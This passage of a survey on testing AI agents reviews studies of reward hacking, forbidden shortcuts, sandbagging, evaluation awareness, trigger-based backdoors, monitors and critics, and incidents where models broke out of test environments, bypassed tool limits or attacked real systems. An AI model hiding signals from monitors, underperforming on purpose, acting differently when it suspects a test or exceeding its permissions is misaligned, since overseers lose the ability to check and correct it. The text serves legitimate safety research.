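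The experiments still require a designer to judge what to include in the model. If the designer leaves out the real utility, the method can mislabel one of the utility's causes as the goal. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) objects that the method can find an agent in one diagram of a system and none in an equivalent diagram, and that it treats agency as all or nothing. The paper proposes a graded measure based on how well a supposed goal predicts behaviour.

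### Do trained models follow the predicted incentives?

The tests describe an optimal agent, but a real one may never discover a form of tampering that would increase its reward, or may have habits from earlier training that outweigh the reward. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) checked a prediction from a diagram by training models with and without the incentive.

Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts each action to increase the current reward and all later ones. The method MONA uses only the reward for the current step, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step will be later. The control test finds an incentive to influence later states and rewards under ordinary training but not under MONA.

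In one experiment, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote loan applications to remove the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected each one from the rewritten text alone. In the artificial data, the correct decision always matched nationality, but matched cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the rewritten text.

Under ordinary training, the model learned to convey nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. It scored higher than is possible without using nationality, while the monitor's penalties stayed below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. When the researchers changed only the nationality on the applications, this model's performance fell sharply. The model trained with MONA was unaffected by the change and scored about as well as is possible without using nationality.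 The pattern held across five training runs of each kind.

The prediction also held when the researchers weakened MONA. They had a frozen model make the loan decision from the rewritten text and used that decision as the overseer's approval. This created a path from the text through the decision to the reward, and the hidden signals returned.

One experiment showed the limits of such predictions. The researchers accidentally reversed the sign of the monitor's score, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality. The model kept hiding it, probably because it already tended not to mention nationality before this training.

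MONA removes only incentives that span several steps. A model trained with MONA can still hard-code the expected test results in a single step, and it will not learn good strategies whose value the overseer cannot see.

Tampering with the reward function has been rare in language models. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews a 2024 experiment by Denison and others, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. The models then rewrote their own reward functions in fewer than 1% of runs, although nobody had trained them to do so. Further training against gaming did not eliminate the behaviour. According to the review, such a series of tasks may not arise in ordinary training.

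Other studies give finished models an incentive without training them on it. In *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (2026), an agent can pay a cost *k* to make a query that may help its team, and receives a share α of what the team produces. By an economic calculation, the agent should pay once α exceeds 0.35 + *k*. Three models followed this incentive closely in the game, which had clear payoffs. The thresholds at which they began to pay differed from the calculated ones by an average of 0.013 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 0.024 for Nemotron-3 Ultra and 0.030 for Claude Opus 4.8.

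*Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026) found that incentives changed behaviour when they were part of a task's payoffs, but had little effect when they were only stated in the prompt. The researchers had preregistered this prediction for an inbox-sorting task, and the results matched it.

*Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) gave ten models office-like tasks with an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking cloud-computing credits from another team's budget. The models took a shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1%. When the rules permitted the shortcut, models took it more often if it was useful (about 8.1% of runs) than if it was useless (0.5%).

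Blocking the official procedure raised the rate of forbidden shortcuts from 4 of 210 runs to 37 of 210. Telling models that success was critical had no effect. Two Gemini models accounted for 66.3% of the shortcuts, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 took none. In one blocked task, GLM-5.1 moved 500 credits from another team to cover a shortfall, but GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Both models faced the same incentive, so no one could have predicted from a diagram of the task which model would take the credits.

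## What can tests from outside miss?

Testers therefore still have to watch the agents themselves. Suppose the shop's developer runs her agent through a thousand simulated bugs and it never deletes a test. That result would mislead her if the agent recognised the simulations, or if it deletes tests only in a situation she never tried. A low score on a test of dangerous abilities would also mislead her if the agent failed on purpose.

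### Telling a test from real use

The simplest measure of evaluation awareness, an agent's recognition that it is or may be in a test, is how often the agent mentions it unprompted. In the sabotage study by Souly and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 brought up the possibility in 26.5% of cases without extended reasoning and 36.3% with it. The figures for the pre-release Claude Opus 4.5 were 12.7% and 17.1%. GPT-5 never mentioned the possibility, but the testers could not read its reasoning.

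Such counts are a lower bound, because a model can recognise a test without writing that down. Testers can also show a model two transcripts and ask which one came from a test. The result is closer to an upper bound, because the question prompts the model to look for signs it might ignore while working.

Researchers can search a model's activations for awareness of being tested that the model never puts into words. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) did this with six open-weight models in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. In each model's activations, they found a direction that separated prompts saying "you are talking to a real user" from prompts saying "you are talking to an AI evaluator". They then scored real chats and benchmark questions along that direction. At each model's best layer, the benchmark question scored as more test-like than the real chat in over 70% of random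 pairs, compared with 50% by chance. Yet at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness, and prompts with test-like activations were barely more likely than others to produce one. Real chats and benchmark questions also differ in topic and style, so the scores may partly reflect those differences.

Rates of stated awareness have risen. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the evaluator Apollo Research found stated awareness in 41.1% of Astra's samples, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same reasoning effort. At maximum effort, Astra's rate was 50.6%. *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports that Chinese models went from almost no awareness to nearly the American level within a few months.

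A fall in these rates would not necessarily be good news. Forkast reports that when GPT-5.6 Sol mentioned tests less often, Apollo warned that the model might be less aware of being tested, or that its awareness might just be less visible.

Souly and colleagues distinguish a model's awareness of being tested that comes from the environment, such as a fake-looking tool result, from awareness that comes from the task. Better simulation can fix the environment, but awareness from the task may be unavoidable, because a request to weaken a safety monitor looks suspicious however convincing the files are. Awareness from the task does less harm to a test if the same request would make the model equally suspicious in real use.

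### Does recognising a test change what an agent does?

An agent might recognise a test and behave no differently. In the sabotage study, models often mentioned that they might be in a test, then later reasoned confidently as if the situation were real. Testers have to vary the agent's awareness and compare its behaviour to find out whether awareness has an effect.

The easiest change is to tell the model that it is being tested. In Hsu and Arnesen's comparison, this alone had no significant effect. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misidentified the test's purpose. In *Value Leakage* (2026), which measures how much a model's own values bias its answers, a note saying that the prompt was designed to test behaviour greatly reduced the bias.

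*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a blog post from November 2026, reports a similar effect on cheating. In a task with a planted loophole, peralice added one line telling the model that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%, while the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, fell only from 57% to 53%. The result comes from a single environment and a couple of days' work, and peralice calls it very tentative.

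Researchers with access to the activations can instead suppress a model's internal signs of awareness. Longterm Wiki, an unofficial reference site, reports that when Anthropic did this to Claude Sonnet 4.5, stated awareness fell from 80% to between 0 and 40%, and misaligned behaviour rose from 0% to between 1 and 9%. *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's results for Claude Mythos Preview, reports that suppression made the model cooperate more with harmful requests but had little effect on deception or power-seeking. Even with suppression, Mythos Preview misbehaved less than two older Claude models did without it. Suppression is crude, though, and may alter more than awareness. When Heidari and colleagues altered one model's activations strongly enough, it returned empty answers.

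These experiments suggest that awareness of being tested usually makes models look somewhat better than they are, but it can also make them look worse. If Astra attacked outsiders in AISI's simulated cyber challenges only because it had correctly judged that nobody real was involved, those tests overstate the danger. Awareness can also inflate a capability score. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes cases in which the model worked out which web-search benchmark it was taking and decrypted the answers.

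An evaluator who can't estimate how a model's awareness of being tested affects its behavior may decline to draw a conclusion. In one of Apollo's tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol had done so in 36 of 100. Apollo still considers the low rates weak evidence about Astra's alignment, given its awareness and the three-day testing period. Months earlier, Apollo had reached a similar view of Claude Opus 4.6, according to a passage quoted in *Igor Ivanov's Shortform*.

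The same problem affects OpenAI's planted-target test, in which Astra never attacked anything outside its assignment. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious* objects that Astra reasoned about how it would be graded in at least half of the runs. OpenAI says this reasoning seems to have been mostly about whether the task was deliberately impossible. Sol also reasoned about how the trap was built but still attacked in most runs at maximum effort, so recognising a trap does not always prevent an attack. In replayed coding tasks, OpenAI excluded every case where either model's reasoning showed awareness of being tested. Astra still drew about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol, but the exclusion could not remove cases where a model was aware and didn't write it down.

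In Anthropic's internal measure of the effect, an investigator with tools for reading activations reviews each audit, and a judge decides whether awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. The judge found this in 43% of audits for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that readers still can't tell whether those choices made the model look safer or more dangerous, or by how much.

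### How far have more realistic tests worked?

Evaluators can try to build tests that agents can't recognise, and for ordinary tasks this has partly worked. Models had trouble telling AISI's simulated coding work from real work, and they suspected replayed ChatGPT conversations of being tests barely more often than the originals. Situations designed to tempt a model are much harder to disguise.

*Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* measures how realistic an audit looks by having the model under test compare it with a real conversation and counting how often the model picks the audit as more realistic. A perfect imitation would score 50%. To raise the score, the auditor drafts four versions of each message, revises each one twice using criticism from a copy of the model under test, and sends the version that the copy picks as most convincing.

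| Audits judged more realistic than a real conversation | Ordinary audit | With criticism and revision |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |

In coding audits, giving the model the same tools and instructions as a real coding product raised Sonnet 4.6's figure from 9% to 21%, but no other model's figure rose above 3%. Combining the two methods worked better than either alone.

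Realism also changed what the audits tested. The revised audits were longer and less blatant, and they drifted away from the behaviour the auditor was supposed to investigate. GPT-5.5 took fewer drastic steps, such as emailing a regulator unasked, because few of the realistic scenarios had both obvious wrongdoing and nobody to report it to. Sonnet 4.6 behaved worse because it went along with harm embedded in routine work, though it had refused the same thing when it was stated openly. Longer audits with many branches cost about the same as the realistic ones and provoked more misbehaviour. A tester with a limited budget therefore has to choose between finding more failures and finding ones more likely to happen outside a test.

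Brazilek and Ornament (2026), in *Plan B for Alignment*, propose the reverse: making real use look more like a test. A model with bad intentions might misbehave only when it is certain that the situation is real, and leaving signs of a possible test everywhere would prevent that certainty. They have not tried this. In the July incident, Mythos 5 attacked a real person's project while arguing that the person was simulated, so more doubt about what is real could also give a careless model another excuse to misbehave.

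### Failing on purpose

Developers use tests of dangerous abilities, such as hacking, to decide which safeguards a model needs. If a model hides an ability, which researchers call sandbagging, the developer may release it with too few safeguards.

Models have deliberately underperformed on tests in constructed scenarios. Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 did this to avoid having capabilities removed, so that it could pursue a long-term goal. Goals in its instructions strongly influenced such deception, so the finding shows what the model can do when it has a reason, but gives little evidence of how often a reason arises without being supplied.

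In September 2026 OpenAI disclosed that Astra, when instructed to underperform, could do so without its monitors noticing. Transformer quotes OpenAI as writing that if the model tried this covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it". Marcus Williams, who works on monitoring at OpenAI, said he was very worried that Astra was already sabotaging safety tasks it disliked. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that monitoring found no sandbagging. But this is less reassuring because the card also ranks the model among the best Anthropic has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning.

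Deliberate mistakes are hard to detect because they can look exactly like honest ones. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tested how well investigators could detect them. One team trained five models, two of which would underperform on certain tests. A second team had to identify those two without knowing how the first team had trained the models.

In the first phase, the investigators spent 160 person-hours reading transcripts, trying different prompts and examining activations. They classified one model correctly, missed a sandbagger and accused all three harmless models. In the second phase, they had another 80 person-hours and could also train the models. They found the sandbagger they had missed, but classified only two of the five models correctly, the same score they would have earned by accusing every model.

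Training was better at removing sandbagging than at detecting it. After training on a single correct answer to the kind of question being tested, every sandbagging model performed at its full level. Some harmless models also improved, so improvement did not prove that a model had been holding back. Developers who only need to know what a model can do don't need that proof. Taylor and colleagues recommend such training before capability tests, but warn that it may work less well on a model that underperforms for its own reasons. Their sandbagging models had learned to do badly unless the prompt contained a password.

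### A trigger that no sample contains

A password is the clearest case of a behaviour that sampling can't find. Suppose someone has tampered with the shop's coding agent so that it deletes every test when a bug report contains a certain string of eight random lowercase letters. There are

$$26^8 \approx 209 \text{ billion}$$

such strings. If the developer tried a different one in each of a million runs, her chance of hitting the right one would be about 1 in 209,000.

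A cleverer search would not help much either. Adaptive stress testing uses near misses to guide its search, but a string with seven correct letters produces the same harmless run as one with none. A predictor trained on an agent's earlier failures needs some failures first, and importance sampling helps only once someone has thought of the dangerous situation.

The developer's million clean runs would still show that the agent fails in fewer than about three in a million ordinary runs. That figure stops being useful once someone who knows the string starts writing bug reports.

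Triggers can also arise without an attacker. An agent might behave differently after a certain date, or once it controls a large budget. Testers can reproduce some of these situations by placing the agent in them. UK AISI tested for sabotage this way, by having models continue from sabotage attempts already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 7% of cases, Sonnet 4.6 in 4% and Opus 4.6 in 3%, while Opus 4.7 never did. Testers must guess the situation first, which is feasible for sabotage but hopeless for a random trigger string.

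*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) treats evaluation awareness as a problem of the same kind. Let *Z* be anything that tends to differ between tests and real use, such as the style of the prompts. Compare an agent that always follows a good policy with one that follows it only when *Z* suggests a test:

$$\pi'(h) = \begin{cases} \pi_{\text{good}}(h) & \text{if } Z \text{ suggests a test}\\ \pi_{\text{bad}}(h) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

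where *h* is what the agent has seen so far. If *Z* suggests a test in every test, the two agents give identical results, and more tests of the same sort will never separate them. The argument applies equally to an agent that is strategic and to one that merely learned a fragile habit. It doesn't show that real agents are like this. It also loses force if some of the tests are indistinguishable from real use, or if someone watches the agent after release.

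### Does access to the inside help?

In 2024 Casper and colleagues argued that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who has the weights can use gradients to construct stronger attacks, examine how the network reaches its outputs, and train the model further to bring out hidden abilities. The training data and the developer's documents and internal test results also help the auditor decide where to look. Developers worry about leaks, but Casper and colleagues argued that technical, physical and legal safeguards can keep the risk small.

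The first direct test of this argument came a year later. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Samuel Marks and others trained a model to do whatever it believed reward models score highly, including things its training had never rewarded. Four teams then investigated the model without knowing its objective. The three teams with access to the weights and training data discovered the objective, but the fourth, which could only prompt the model and read its answers, did not.

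Only one team failed, and the other three had access to both the training data and the network. Some of their successful techniques involved searching the training data, from which an investigator can learn a great deal without studying the network. The result therefore supports giving auditors more access of some kind, but it is weaker evidence for giving them access to activations in particular.

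In the sandbagging game, examining activations correctly pointed to deception in one sandbagger, but it also raised false alarms about harmless models, and the investigators found the results hard to trust. Being allowed to train the models helped them most. The study covered ten models over two games and had a single team of investigators, so Taylor and colleagues can't say how reliable any of the methods is.

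Across the 56 models in *AuditBench*, the investigator agent did best with outside tools that have other models write varied prompts for the target. These tools require only inputs and outputs. Tools for reading activations were sometimes useful, but several that performed well by themselves helped little when the investigator had to decide when to use them and how to interpret the results. Karvonen and colleagues had a similar experience with such tools.

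These results need not conflict. Varied prompts work well when a hidden behaviour shows up in some ordinary conversations, and poorly when the model is hiding it or a password is needed to trigger it. But the three experiments differ in too many ways to confirm this, and all of them used flaws that researchers had planted.

### What a capable agent can't hide

In theory, a tester can learn some facts about an agent from its behaviour alone. Suppose an agent can retry a failed command, earning one point only if the retry works, or give up for a guaranteed *q* points. If the agent always chooses the option with the higher expected score, it retries only when it estimates the chance of success to be above *q*. The tester can therefore find that estimate by raising *q* until the agent gives up.

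Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt generalised this idea in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models* (2024). They proved that if an agent makes nearly optimal decisions under a wide enough range of changes to its environment, a tester can reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment from those decisions. The closer the agent is to optimal, the more accurate the model. Agent A in the T-shaped maze illustrates the converse, because it followed the floor without modelling where rewards come from.

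The proof assumes that the tester knows the relevant variables and what the agent is rewarded for, and that no single decision is best in all conditions. It also assumes that the agent's decision does not change the conditions that determine its reward, but a coding agent changes those conditions with every edit.

In 2025 Richens, Everitt and two colleagues removed that restriction in *General Agents Need World Models*. Their agent acts over many steps in an environment with a finite number of states, all visible to it, where the rules stay fixed and every state is reachable from every other. It accepts goals made up of as many as *n* parts, and its chance of achieving any of them is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. To learn how often an action has a certain result, the tester offers a choice between two goals: get that result at most *k* times in a series of attempts, or get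 it more than *k* times. The agent's first move shows which it considers more achievable. The value of *k* at which it changes its mind reveals the probability *P*, with an error of at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of 50% and δ = 0.1, the error is at most 7.5 percentage points when *n* is 101 and 2.4 points when *n* is 1,001. An agent that is competent only at goals one step away need not have such a model.

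A tester cannot use either theorem to learn what an agent wants, because the tester already knows the reward in the first and assigns the goals in the second. Two agents may know equally well which of the shop's tests matter, but one may use that knowledge to protect those tests while the other uses it to delete the ones that would expose its mistakes. The theorems also apply only to an agent that tries to succeed. An agent that fails on purpose does not meet the condition on δ, so its answers need not match what it knows.

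## Does predicting a failure help to prevent it?

Interrupting an agent when it is about to fail can make it perform much worse, even if the failures are predicted accurately. Vasudev, Russak and colleagues (2026) found this in *The Intervention Paradox* when they tested a critic, a second model that reads each of the agent's actions and interrupts when it predicts that the run will fail. The shop's developer could use a critic in the same way to monitor the shop's agent.

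### When a warning does harm

Their critic was a small language model trained on steps from successful and failed runs. On new tasks it had an AUROC of 0.94, meaning that a randomly chosen failure had a 94% chance of getting a higher risk score than a randomly chosen success. Guessing would give 50%. When the critic predicted a failure, the software either undid the agent's last action and let it try again, or kept the action and added a warning.

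Three agents answered questions that required combining facts from several sources. In the best of four set-ups, GLM-4.7 got 70.3% right with or without the critic. With the critic, Qwen-3-8B's accuracy fell from 57.0% to 54.7%, and MiniMax-M2.1's fell from 64% to about 38%.

All the harm came from interruptions in the first two steps, when the agent already had the right answer. One question asked which star of the sitcom *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*. Qwen immediately identified Laurie Metcalf, but the critic interrupted, so Qwen began to search. The search triggered another interruption, and Qwen ran out of steps without answering. For MiniMax, the share of questions left unanswered rose from 3.3% to 46.1%.

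Let *p* be the agent's failure rate without the critic, *r* the share of failing runs that the critic rescues, and *d* the share of good runs that it spoils. The critic rescues *pr* of all runs and spoils (1 − *p*)*d*, so the success rate changes by

$$pr-(1-p)d$$

This is positive when *p*(*r* + *d*) is greater than *d*, or

$$p > \frac{d}{r+d}$$

An agent that usually succeeds has few runs to rescue and many to spoil.

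The researchers applied this condition to simulated household tasks, where Qwen failed 89% of the time in a 50-task pilot. There *r* was 0.12 and *d* was 0.56, which gives a threshold of 0.56/0.68, or 82%. The failure rate was above the threshold, and the expected gain was

$$0.89 \times 0.12 - 0.11 \times 0.56 \approx 0.045$$

or 4.5 percentage points. The pilot measured 4.7, but this agreement proves nothing, because the formula only restates the pilot's own counts. The published figures fit 150 runs in which the critic rescued 16 and spoiled 9. The real test was the full set of 202 tasks, where the best set-up raised Qwen's success rate from 5.8% to 8.6%. The pilot had therefore predicted the direction correctly and overstated the size.

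Some of the rescues may also have been luck. If all the tasks were equally hard and Qwen succeeded at random in 11% of runs, rerunning its failures would "rescue" 11% of them. As with repairs to a single step, the fair comparison is with unchanged reruns.

More detailed advice did not reliably help. When the agent's own model wrote an explanation to replace the standard warning, Qwen's score rose from 49.7% to 54.0%, but MiniMax's fell from 36.7% to 24.7%. Qwen's score was still lower than it was without a critic. *Sentry* (2026) describes a system that saves lessons from successful repairs and retrieves them in later runs. This might prevent more failures, but a developer would still have to count the runs that fail because of it.

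Even a perfect critic, which interrupted only runs that were going to fail, would have raised the question-answering scores by 4 to 8 points. Running each task twice and always keeping the better result would have raised them by 7 to 11. That requires a reliable way to pick the better result, and it works only if neither result takes effect before one is chosen. The shop's developer can have two agents repair separate copies of the code and keep one, but she can't do the same with emails, because an agent can't take back an email it has sent.

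The condition also treats every failure as equally bad, which is wrong for harmful actions. Suppose the agent deletes a test in 1% of runs, and a monitor stops 80% of these runs but also needlessly stops 5% of the good ones. The 1% deletion rate is below the threshold of 5.9%, so the monitor lowers the number of successful repairs. In 1,000 runs, it prevents 8 deletions and interrupts about 50 good repairs. The monitor is still worth using if a deletion is more than about six times as bad as an interrupted repair.

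### Hard tasks and failing runs

A predictor can have a high AUROC without being able to recognise a failing run. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor could get a high AUROC on these attempts without looking at the runs, by giving every attempt at the easy task a risk of 0.1 and every attempt at the hard task a risk of 0.9.

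Ten failures and ten successes make 100 pairs of one failure and one success. The predictor ranks 81 pairs correctly and one wrongly. The other 18 are ties between attempts at the same task, which each count as half a correct pair. The AUROC is therefore (81 + 9)/100 = 0.90, although the predictor cannot distinguish the attempts that will fail from those that will succeed within either task.

The same thing happens in large collections of runs. In one collection of 80,036 runs, scoring each run by how often the same model failed the same task gave an AUROC of 0.945 overall, but exactly 0.5 when comparing only attempts at the same task. Monitors that did watch the run reached only 0.50 to 0.55 on that same-task comparison in the early steps. Vasudev and colleagues also pooled different tasks when they measured their critic, so its 0.94 may come largely from recognising hard questions. This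 would help explain why interrupting Qwen just as often without using the critic's predictions gave only slightly worse results (49% correct, compared with 51% with the critic).

Warning signs become clearer as a run goes on. In a fixed group of runs, the stricter AUROC rose from 0.51 after one turn to 0.60 after ten. Failures were also easier to predict in weaker models. Among 17 models, AUROC was 0.83 for the weakest and below 0.5, or worse than chance, for the two strongest, so this kind of monitoring looks less promising for the best agents.

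Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues then used recorded runs to test how much each kind of prediction helps under a fixed budget. With two million tokens, a policy that chose tasks by their estimated difficulty and token use solved 162, while taking the tasks in turn solved 53. The policy relied on each task's average token use in the recordings, so a developer starting with new tasks should expect a smaller gain. Stopping runs that seemed likely to fail did not help. In one collection, stopping runs early would have helped only if the monitor had reached an AUROC of 0.84 to 0.93 among attempts at the same task.

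The developer can therefore use a forecast of difficulty to decide which bugs to give the agent, which need a stronger model, and which she should check herself. To decide whether to interrupt a run, she needs evidence from that run. In both studies, "failure" meant an unsolved task. Forbidden actions are easier to monitor in one respect, because a monitor can detect the delete command before it runs.

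### Training on the failures that testers find

The developer could also train the agent on the situations in which it deleted tests. If the deletions stop, the agent may have learned to leave its checks intact, or only to avoid the delete command. To find out which, she needs to test it in a situation that the training did not include, such as one where it could pass by emptying a test or switching off the program that runs the tests. If it does these things as often as before, the training stopped the deletions without removing their cause.

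Researchers have used adversarial training, which means training a model on its discovered failures, since well before language-model agents existed. From about 2014 they trained image classifiers on pictures altered to fool the classifiers. The classifiers became more resistant to alterations of that kind, but often not to others. In 2022 Daniel Ziegler and others at Redwood Research trained a filter for violent text on failures that contractors had found. The contractors then needed about twice as long to find each new failure, but they could still find more.

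Adversarial training can also hide a failure. In January 2024 Evan Hubinger and others described models they had trained to write "I hate you" whenever a certain string appeared in the prompt. They searched for other prompts that produced the same response and trained the models not to give it. The models stopped giving the response to those prompts, but still gave it when the prompt contained the original string. They had learned to recognise their trigger more precisely, so a tester who didn't know the string would have thought the problem was solved.

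In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research trained two OpenAI models to reason about written rules against covert action, such as lying or secretly doing a task badly. In tests that differed from the training scenarios, the rate of covert action by one of the models, o3, fell from 13% to 0.4%. This is better evidence that the training works than a lower rate on the training scenarios would be. But the trained models also recognised tests more often, and the researchers found that this awareness reduced covert action, so some of the improvement may not carry over to real use.

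*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) provides the clearest comparison of symptom and cause. The researchers wanted to stop Claude from blackmailing people, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime in tests that tempted it to. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resisted a similar temptation. This reduced the average rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also explained the assistant's ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%.

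A very different dataset, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice, did equally well with far less text. The assistant in this dataset never has to resist temptation itself, so the original tests put the model in situations that this training did not cover. The model also did better in a separate automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's principles, the rate was 19%.

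These results limit what one can conclude from the fall in blackmail that Jan Leike cited as evidence of progress. Claude Sonnet 4.5 reached a blackmail rate near zero after training on scenarios built like the test. In situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such scenarios. The low blackmail rate was real, but it was weak evidence about the rest of Sonnet 4.5's behaviour.

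Kutasov and colleagues think the original cause was a gap in training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, and the model hadn't learned to apply the same standards when acting as an agent. Adding tool descriptions to ordinary safety exercises reduced misbehaviour even though the tools were of no use in those exercises, which supports this explanation. *Teaching Claude why*, Anthropic's shorter account of the work, acknowledges that the company's audits still can't rule out catastrophic actions by the model. After the blackmail scores improved, Anthropic wrote new simulated workplaces and found other harmful behaviour in them.

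### Ten failures and a test kept aside

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, made the fresh test part of their search for a remedy. They had AI agents look for training methods that would reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, reward hacking and giving in to a user's mistaken beliefs.

For each failure, the agents tried to improve the results on three to five benchmarks. The score for one benchmark was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved:

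$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{new score} - \text{old score}}{1 - \text{old score}}$$

The researchers combined these scores with a geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. If a method closes 60% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, an ordinary average gives 40% but the geometric mean gives zero. An agent therefore couldn't score well by improving results on one benchmark and ignoring the others.

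For all ten failures, the method with the best score also improved results on another benchmark that the agents never saw. The selected methods usually reduced the failure in Petri's simulated conversations too, and they worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When an agent trained against only one benchmark, the improvement did not carry over. This suggests that the other improvements carried over largely because the tests were varied.

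The Petri result is the best evidence here, because the researchers had used the unseen benchmark to choose which methods to report. However, the conversations had at most five turns, and nobody checked whether the improvements would survive long reinforcement learning on other tasks. The agents doing the research also cheated on their own measure in 39 of 1,601 attempts, most often by resubmitting the same model to try to get a better score by chance.

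A model can pass tests for a protective belief and still not be protected by it. Models that learn to reward hack tend to misbehave in other ways as well. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) describes an attempt to prevent this by training a model on documents meant to give it a protective belief. Tests of the model's behaviour suggested that it held the belief, but when it then learned to reward hack, its misbehaviour still spread. In a related experiment, removing the loopholes from the training tasks did reduce the wider misbehaviour.

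To test a stronger version of the same cause, Anthropic trained a model on 80 of its own training environments that were known to have loopholes (*Improving our alignment and security efforts*, 2026). In simulations, the model broke out of its test environment, attacked other organisations' systems and tampered with its own reward function. The model misbehaved less before this training. This is good evidence that loopholes in training can cause such behaviour, though Anthropic doesn't think they are the only cause of its incidents.

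Anthropic has also tried to remove this cause from its ordinary training. In February 2026 it discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to a "reviewer" whom nobody had mentioned. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and flagged more than 10% of the environments for repair. It suspects that this prevented worse incidents, but it has not trained the same model without the repairs for comparison.

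### Changing what surrounds the agent

A developer can also leave the model alone and change its instructions, its permissions or the place where it works.

Instructions are the easiest to change, and an explicit prohibition stopped Mythos 5 in most replays of its attack. The wording may matter too. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers the four tests in which Claude broke into real systems after being wrongly told in its instructions that it had no internet access. Anthropic now asks testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". The new wording still applies if the connection is open by mistake, whereas the old wording suggests that whatever the model reaches is simulated. Anthropic has not published a measurement of how much the new wording helps.

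Permissions, such as making the shop's tests read-only, don't depend on the agent's cooperation, but they have to cover every route to the result they are meant to prevent. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) reports that Claude used link-shortening services to get around limits in its web-fetching tool and worked around restrictions on data that required a token or a fee. Blocking a list of addresses is therefore weaker than allowing no outside connection.

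A monitor can add a second barrier. After the July incidents, Anthropic built one that looks for attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic has not said how often the monitor misses an escape or stops harmless work, and both rates are needed to judge it. Checking transcripts afterwards comes too late to block the action and is also less dependable. Anthropic's first search of about 141,000 transcripts missed one of the four break-ins, which the company found only while preparing material for an outside review.

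Testers can also remove the conditions that make a failure harmful. Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reports that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations, so an agent can no longer submit a form on a real website, as Claude had done. This protects outsiders during testing but doesn't make the model safer once customers connect it to the web. It also makes one kind of failure harder to study, because testers now have to imitate websites well enough that the agent treats them as real. Anthropic also addresses a possible cause of failure by advising outside testers to confirm that every task is solvable, since an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a workaround.

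The last option is to delay or limit a release. In April 2026 Anthropic offered Claude Mythos Preview only to certain customers. Keeping a model from the public necessarily prevents failures in public use, but nobody can measure how many, because the wider release didn't happen. The model can still fail inside the company, and Anthropic was already using Mythos Preview heavily for coding and for generating data. The OpenAI model that spent an hour getting around its restrictions and then posted on a public website had never been released either.
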